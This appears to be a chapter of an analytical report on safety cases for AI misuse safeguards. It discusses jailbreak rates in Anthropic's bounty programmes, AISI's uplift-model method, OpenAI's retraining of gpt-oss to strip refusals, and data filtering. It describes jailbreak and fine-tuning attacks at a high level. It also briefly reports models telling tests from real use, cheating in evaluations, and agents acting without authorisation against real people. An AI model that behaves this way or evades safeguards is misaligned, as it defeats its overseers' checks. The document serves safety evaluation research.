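The evidence that the production version is more robust is weaker than it appears in the table, because testers made far fewer attempts on it. At the oldest system's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, testers would find an average of about 1.1 in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−1.1), or roughly one in three. So this result could easily have occurred even if the production version were no more robust against universal jailbreaks than the oldest system.

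The third system had a more convincing record. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, the chance of that result would have been only about 4%. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks that the bounty testers had missed.

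In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than the forecast of one day in five to ten. Its outside firms had found none in private forums either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places. Testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had taken longer to fix these than it had hoped. Anyone else who secretly discovered one of them would have had more time to use it.

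Some of Anthropic's other judgements had become more cautious. In May it had called it "unlikely" that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone. It now called this "plausible", although it still thought such jailbreaks were scarce and usually damaged the model's answers. It described misuse of a trusted user's exemption as unlikely "though not implausible". By then, one life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users. Anthropic had also given less priority to monitoring past conversations, one of the original backups, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

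Anthropic disclosed a more serious gap in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening. A software setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor planned red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

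None of the seven routes describes this gap. The fourth is the closest, but Anthropic had not knowingly exempted these contractors or vetted them itself. Like the 128 tokens in the first study, the gap came from the software around the classifiers, and red-teaming the public product would not have revealed it. It also raises doubt about whether Anthropic had met the first of the seven criteria, which was to have sufficiently mapped the ways to misuse its models. Anthropic itself wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

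In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people in its bounty programme on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system matched the best human attack in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic compared the attacks question by question, so the results do not establish that the system found universal jailbreaks. But they show that the 33 to 50 hours of skilled work required in the 2025 public challenge are no longer a good measure of the effort an attack takes, at least for someone who can build a similar system.

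## Turning attack effort into a risk estimate at the UK AI Security Institute

In Anthropic's bounty programmes, the testers who found universal jailbreaks in Opus 4's original classifiers took an average of 27 hours. Whether that is enough depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how soon they would give up. Anthropic's argument for Opus 4 included no way to work that out, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to supply one. Its method is to measure the effort needed to get past a set of safeguards, estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would stop, and calculate the risk from the rest.

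### Five principles

In February 2025, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the kinds of attacker it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some keep people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. AISI left protection against theft of the model out of scope.
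3. Document evidence that the safeguards suffice, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of this evidence or check the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. AISI encourages developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and to publish a redacted version.

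The full paper, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, came with a template of questions for developers. But a developer could answer them all and still not know how many hours of attack a safeguard should withstand. In May, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed which measure of a safeguard's strength to use and what value of that measure corresponds to a given level of risk.

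AISI staff and outside researchers wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked example of how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a stated level. The paper presents this as one of several possible approaches.

### Measuring the effort

The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Only projects that last more than two weeks count as attempts.

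The developer trains the assistant to refuse and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It also checks users' identities and bans people who keep making suspicious requests. It pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains its models to block the jailbreaks it has found.

To test this, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project, with each stage making up the same share of the requests as it would for a real attacker. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them.

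A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Its members can attempt the requests in any order, reword them or break them up, and use whatever a novice could obtain, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). As in Anthropic's public challenge, the red-teamers learn their scores, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's.

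For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The curve is much more informative than "broken" or "not broken". A red-teamer who needs 40 hours for the first request and five minutes for each one after that has probably found a universal jailbreak, while one who needs three hours for every request has not.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because a red-teamer who kept losing accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adds hours to their total time. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team cannot use.

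The daily retraining also needs an adjustment, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before any retraining took place. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could not use more than three answers a day, so in the test the developer also retrains its models each time a red-teamer has had three requests fulfilled.

### From hours to expected harm

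The next step is an "uplift model", which converts hours into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, and the average damage that a successful attempt would do, *D*. They also estimate the probability *p*(*t*) that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in time *t*, which Clymer and colleagues call the time-cost curve. Finally, they estimate how long novices are willing to keep going, as a distribution *f*(*t*). The expected harm in a year is then

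*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Safeguards change the time-cost curve. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a week, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks with the unprotected assistant. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) weeks, then

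*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them.

The novice reaches the same chance of success but reaches it later, and some novices will have given up by then. (The printed formula for a world without the assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that no protected assistant could ever add risk.)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people a year attempt an attack that takes 20 weeks of full-time work without the model and 10 weeks with an unprotected version of it. Forty of them would keep going for 10 weeks, and the number still working halves with every five weeks after that. One in ten of those who finish the work succeeds.

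| | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Unprotected model | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Protected model | 18 | 13 | 1.3 |

The unprotected model adds three successes a year and the protected one adds 0.3, so the safeguards prevent 90% of the added successes. They do this by adding eight weeks, or 320 hours, to each attacker's work. If the project takes 100 requests, that is a little over three extra hours per request.

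The result is proportional to *a* and *D*. If experts' estimate of the number of attempts is ten times too low, the estimated risk will be too, and red-teaming would not reveal the mistake. The 90% does not depend on either number, so the method is better at comparing two sets of safeguards than at showing that one of them is adequate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally more helpful than having no model, but they advise caution whenever a conclusion depends heavily on its details.

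Time is also the only obstacle in the model. Some novices may lack the skill to find a jailbreak however long they try, and others may stop because they fear the developer will report them to the police. Safeguards help more against those people than the number of hours indicates.

### A threshold and a month to respond

The developer's main claim is that the expected harm added by the assistant stays below a threshold, *T*. Clymer and colleagues base *T* on the risk levels in the developer's safety policy. The safeguards should reduce the risk to that of a less capable model in a lower category. Someone still has to convert a word such as "moderate" into a number of deaths or dollars of damage per year.

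In the invented example, suppose *T* is 0.6 extra successes a year. The protected model adds 0.3, so the developer can release it. Then a public jailbreak removes the safeguards' effect for a fifth of the year, which is the upper end of what Anthropic forecast for Opus 4. The model now adds

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.84.

This total is above *T*, and 0.6 of it comes from the one-fifth of the year without protection. Improving the safeguards from 90% to 99% effective would reduce the total only to about 0.62, while halving the time the jailbreak works would reduce it to 0.57.

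The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe makes three promises. It will not release a model whose estimated risk is above *T*. It will keep red-teaming after release, giving testers months to look for new attacks and letting them search for jailbreaks others have found. If it estimates that risk will exceed *T*, it will correct the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

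Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation. Novices start their projects at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because most novices still have much of the work ahead of them. With the example's settings, risk takes three months to reach *T*, so a developer who responds within one month acts well before then.

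The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not lead more people to make an attempt, which seems optimistic for a method that spreads online. It also leaves out what happens after the developer fixes the jailbreak. Anyone who saved the assistant's answers while the jailbreak worked can keep using them, so risk may fall as slowly as it rose.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their method therefore suits biological weapons, which take long laboratory work, better than cyberattacks. Mythos Preview took over the simulated corporate network, a task that would have taken a human expert only about 20 hours.

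### The claims in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues arrange the whole argument as a tree, in which lower claims support higher ones. In slightly simplified form, it looks like this:

| Claim | Support in the example |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant adds less risk than *T* | Claims 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1. It could add that much risk only by helping novices along one route | Expert assessment of capability tests |
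| 2. While the safeguards and promises hold, risk along that route stays below *T* | Claims 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 |
| 2.1. The developer will correct the deployment within a month of identifying a problem | Its written policies |
| 2.2. The tests do not understate the risk a month ahead | Claims (a) to (g) |
| (a) The test requests represent real ones | Expert assessment |
| (b) The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | A comparison, and experts' view that novices cannot use more than three answers a day |
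| (c) Red-teamers are more competent than novices on average, with similar resources and good incentives | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| (d) The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think the exceptions implausible |
| (e) The tests do not overstate the cost of bans | The second red team and expert adjustments |
| (f) The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment |
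| (g) The simulation does not understate the effect of a sudden failure | Expert assessment |
| 2.3. The resulting estimate is below *T* | The calculation |
| 3. The safeguards stay in place | Written policies, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

This is much better than seven judgements of "unlikely", because a critic can see which claim a doubt affects. But expert judgement is part of the support for six of the claims and all of the support for three. Several claims also still assert that something does not exist, so they need the same kind of negative evidence as before.

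**The requests are representative.** This assumption means that attackers have no equally useful requests that are much easier to get past the safeguards. Where a field offers many ways of causing harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent ones. If nobody can jailbreak the model for those, it should be safe for the others too. That works only if the experts can tell which requests are easiest. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described uneven protection even within a single category of misuse, where models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

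**The red team outperforms real novices.** The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. They own no shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release. These are good reasons to expect red-teamers to beat the average novice, but the harm will come from the most successful novices, who may have help. If an expert sells them a jailbreak, the developer's case relies on the red team being able to buy it too. Attack tools also keep changing, and tests done by hand don't show what an attacker could do with an automated system like the one Anthropic built.

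**No other route to serious harm exists.** Claim 1 is about what the model cannot do. It covers every other kind of harm within the class of risk that the case addresses, as well as other kinds of attacker, such as skilled groups and people who steal the model. The developer needs evidence to rule out each of these, and Anthropic found such evidence increasingly hard to obtain even for particular thresholds. If a second route turned out to matter, the developer would need another set of requests and another uplift model, and would have to add the two risks together.

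**The model behaves the same in tests as in use.** Clymer and colleagues considered three ways this could fail. The model might misbehave on rare occasions, but they thought an assistant unable to cause large-scale harm by itself was unlikely to misbehave just when a novice needed it to. Someone might have planted a hidden weakness in its training data, but they knew of no plausible group with both the opportunity and a wish to help novices. Or the model might pretend to share its developer's aims during tests. They doubted that a model would have hidden aims that led it to help novices, or that current models could keep up the pretence reliably enough to pass safety testing.

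They wrote this in May 2025 about an assistant that mostly answers questions, and it is less reassuring for later systems. AISI accepted in its December report that models can sometimes tell tests from real use, although it knew of no model that had underperformed on purpose without being told to. In 2026, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one routine test. Developers can no longer easily assume that a model is incapable of causing harm by itself, although none of this shows that a model has refused requests in tests that it would answer in use.

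Claims (b) and (f) in the tree also share the assumption that a novice gains nothing from more than a few answers a day. A novice who copied 50 answers in an afternoon would get more out of each jailbreak than the tests allow for, and would spend less time evading safeguards than the uplift model predicts. The two claims could therefore fail together, like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

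### What monitoring can replace

With continuous testing, a developer needs to argue only that nobody will find a serious jailbreak in the next month or so, and it can renew the argument with fresh evidence when that period ends. Otherwise, it would have to argue before release that nobody will find one for as long as the model is in use, a claim it could not support. The shorter period helps if the harm takes months to carry out and the developer can cut off access.

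However, the month starts only when the developer identifies a problem, so a jailbreak that a few people keep to themselves would not change the risk estimate. Repeating the same search every month adds little if its method cannot find the vulnerability.

The classifiers did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms for about eleven months, and a one-month deadline would have begun only when someone noticed the gap. Clymer and colleagues support claim 3 partly by pointing out that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, a software setting caused the gap, and no outsider was involved.

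Monitoring can't replace the experts' estimates either. If the list of requests is wrong, the red team will keep producing reassuring curves from it. The developer also can't easily check the final figure against what actually happens. Suppose a model would lead to four successful attacks per thousand years without safeguards and 1.3 with them. The chance of a year with no attack would be 99.6% without safeguards and 99.9% with them, so a year without an attack would be almost no evidence of whether the safeguards worked.

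Pessimistic assumptions can allow for all these doubts, but Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too cautious could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave it to future research to design tests that are reliable without being very pessimistic.

### Jailbreaks in every system tested

AISI's tests provide some of the figures that such a case would need. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems reliably gave forbidden information that was about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Anthropic had argued that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, but AISI's experts could evidently find ones that did little damage.

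The time and skill that a jailbreak needed varied widely:

| When | Safeguards tested | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | One leading system, against biological misuse | About 10 minutes of an expert's time, using a publicly known weakness |
| Six months later | Another leading system, against biological misuse | More than 7 hours of expert work and a new universal jailbreak |
| February 2026 | The best-defended systems | An automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks |
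| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, against cyber misuse | A universal jailbreak after 6 hours |

AISI concluded from the data in the first two rows that the effort needed had risen about 40-fold between systems released six months apart. It limited this claim to "certain models and categories of harmful requests", and the comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended fields. Part of the increase may come from fixing a single known weakness, since the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a method someone else had already published. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one.

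Elsewhere, AISI saw much less progress. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and the same model was often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it. That is encouraging because a company can decide to do the work, but it gives no reason to expect the next model to be safer without it.

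The GPT-5.5 result shows how quickly such a measurement can go out of date. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had already changed.

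### What seven hours would stop

A 40-fold increase in effort does not mean a 40-fold reduction in risk. In the invented example, for instance, attackers already had to be willing to work for at least 10 weeks. The next table applies several amounts of effort to that example, including both of AISI's times and the 27 hours from Anthropic's bounty programme, but the resulting numbers of people and attacks are still invented.

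| Time spent getting past the safeguards | People who last long enough | Successes added by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes, once | 40 | 3.0 |
| 7 hours, once | 39 | 2.9 |
| 27 hours, once | 36 | 2.6 |
| 70 hours, once | 31 | 2.1 |
| 7 hours on each of 50 working days | 12 | 0.2 |

If a universal jailbreak keeps working, the attacker has to develop it only once. The seven hours that AISI's expert took then add little to a 10-week project, and the safeguards prevent almost nothing. Even a novice who takes ten times as long loses less than two weeks.

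The last row assumes that the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day, so the attacker has to find a new one every working day. Each still takes seven hours to find, but the total is now 350 hours, and the safeguards remove more than 90% of the added risk. The time needed to find a jailbreak is therefore informative only when combined with how long the jailbreak keeps working. This scenario is demanding, though, because the developer would have to notice every jailbreak on the day somebody first used it, and the attacker would have to avoid saving up answers.

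Effort also depends on the attacker's tools. The technique that AISI announced in February 2026 is automated, so hours of human work are becoming a less useful measure of effort. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures money instead. It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The figures for the first two models are upper bounds, since a more skilled attacker might have spent less, and the results for the other two show only that FAR.AI's own search failed.

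The chemical and biological misuse benchmarks in the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* cover 54 models. They measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, but not the effort it takes. For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Like the earlier Astra refusal rate, these averages do not show whether an attacker can repeat a success at will, which matters a great deal in an uplift model.

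Developers also need to know how much a particular jailbreak helps an attacker. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks roughly as security engineers grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grades would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It would not provide the number of attempts or the persistence of the attackers, the inputs that AISI's method most obviously lacks.

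AISI's record also depends on companies' willingness to provide their models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. AISI has nevertheless published tests of two later OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Those tests ran with the cyber safeguards turned off, so they measure the models' capabilities, not how long a jailbreak takes.

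## OpenAI's open-weight models and the case without safeguards

The safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketched gives a developer a month to respond when a safeguard fails. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't respond, because anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, without classifiers or account bans, and the developer can't patch or recall the copies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, people can retrain an open-weight model for harmful uses or undo its safety training. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken that training when they adapt a model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

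OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone modify them. It had trained both models to refuse harmful requests, but it did not argue that the refusals would last. Instead, it tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by retraining it. OpenAI then argued that even this version stayed below the High level in its *Preparedness Framework* and added little to what people could already do with existing open models.

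### OpenAI as the attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Other developers had reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

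The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to search the web and gave it both public and internal biology questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and blocked the websites that gave away the solutions.

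The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not retrain the open-weight models.

### What the retrained model could do

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives human scores for most of the biology tests:

| Test | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
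| --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above it; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above it, but below o3 |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two, about level with o3 |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (experts' consensus) | Below both |
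| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below it |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

In the paper's tests of a near-final version of gpt-oss, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on obscure laboratory knowledge. In the model card's tests of the release version, o3 was still ahead, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI and found the retrained model about equal to o3 on average.

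Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and the model rarely chose to browse the web. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but not someone searching for flaws in software on their own computer.

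OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

### The reviewers' objections

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR wrote its account under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the text, and METR removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request.

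METR concentrated on ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Much of the case that o3, and a model no better than o3, were below High therefore depended on this one skill.

ProtocolQA had problems that inflated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. It also added the training data on faulty protocols and built the test on unpublished protocols, which uses procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not online. The retrained model fell short on that test too, so the conclusion depends less on ProtocolQA. But the new test compares models and experts on only 52 questions. A score near 36% therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the test can't distinguish a model slightly below the expert line from one that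 has reached it.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap.

The third concerned an attacker who uses a stronger closed model for most of the work and an open one for whatever the closed model refuses. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate what an attacker could do with both. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in its tests, so the estimate would show little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves the threat from using both models together unmeasured.

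METR's main remaining criticism was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not tell METR what they were. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

### A claim of inability

OpenAI's argument is what safety researchers call an inability argument. The developer claims that the model cannot do unacceptable harm even without safeguards, so it doesn't need to show that any safeguard works. A new jailbreak would not refute the argument, because OpenAI had already removed the model's refusals. A gap like the one Anthropic found on its contractor platforms would not refute it either, because the argument doesn't rely on classifiers.

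However, OpenAI's evidence for the claim is still a negative result. Its strength depends on *d*, here the chance that OpenAI's retraining would have brought gpt-oss up to High if later attackers could do the same.

Few attackers in August 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods or its internal data. But Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why OpenAI's engineers might have fallen short of the model's full capability. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try systems that divide the work among several AI agents. They also did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. Many of the model's failures on cybersecurity tasks came from giving up too soon or misjudging time limits, which better surrounding software might partly correct.

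The threat model also left out some actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could start from that version without needing a million dollars.

OpenAI did its search once, in the summer of 2025, but people can keep retraining gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. An attacker who repeats the search now can use a much stronger model than o3 to write the training data. Coding agents also reduce the expertise required. In a case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, someone without a biology background used one to undo a specialised biology model's data filtering in a weekend. If a later method brought gpt-oss to High capability, OpenAI could do nothing about the existing copies.

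The developer's case also gets stronger as the model ages, because few attackers would spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss if a newer open model did better without retraining.

### Comparison with what is already available

OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss made little difference. Some of the evidence for this is positive, because Kimi K2's score shows an ability in a model that people could already download. SecureBio first compared the retrained gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

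The comparison was stricter for gpt-oss than for its rivals because OpenAI had retrained only its own model. The rivals' worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than their scores. Wallace and colleagues also used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. That version is a relevant measure of what attackers could already do only to the extent that o3's safeguards fail.

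Small increases in capability can still add up across releases. If every developer may release a model that scores three points above the best open one, ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. For gpt-oss, that assessment depends again on the inability argument.

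### Safeguards that survive retraining

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights. When these are added after a model's main training, attackers can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind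 of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs around $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend 10,000 times as much. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the collection they used, together with its related tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much harder it would be to assemble truly dangerous data, or how well retraining on it would work.

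Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. Filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A second method, circuit breaking, stopped models from using the passage by disrupting their internal processing of harmful topics. No defence the researchers tested withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is true of a single fact but less so of a long project that combines many.

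They tested small models with multiple-choice questions, and they expect filtering to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Even for knowledge, the result may not hold for every kind of model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that dangerous knowledge may persist in models trained on genetic sequences, and that common techniques can recover it.

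Lighter filtering may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones since gpt-oss. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI did not make a special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheap to run. At the developer's advertised price, a long attack on a simulated network with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19, and 367 attempts would cost about $440.

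That month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April, in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

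That one success rules out an inability argument for attacks on small, weakly defended networks that K3 has been given access to. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. This failure is much weaker evidence about what K3 could do if attackers retrained it, because the testers reported no attempt to retrain it.

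A study of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, did include retraining. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of computing to cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. The study also found that K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that even the older Opus 4 could help significantly with weapons, so it would have been difficult to argue that K2.5 could not.

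*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats testing a model's worst-case behaviour under malicious retraining as necessary before an open-weight release, but there is no agreed way to do this well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

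Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. The developer of such a model could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The developer could still argue that similar models were already available, but this would not show that the risk was low.

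## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

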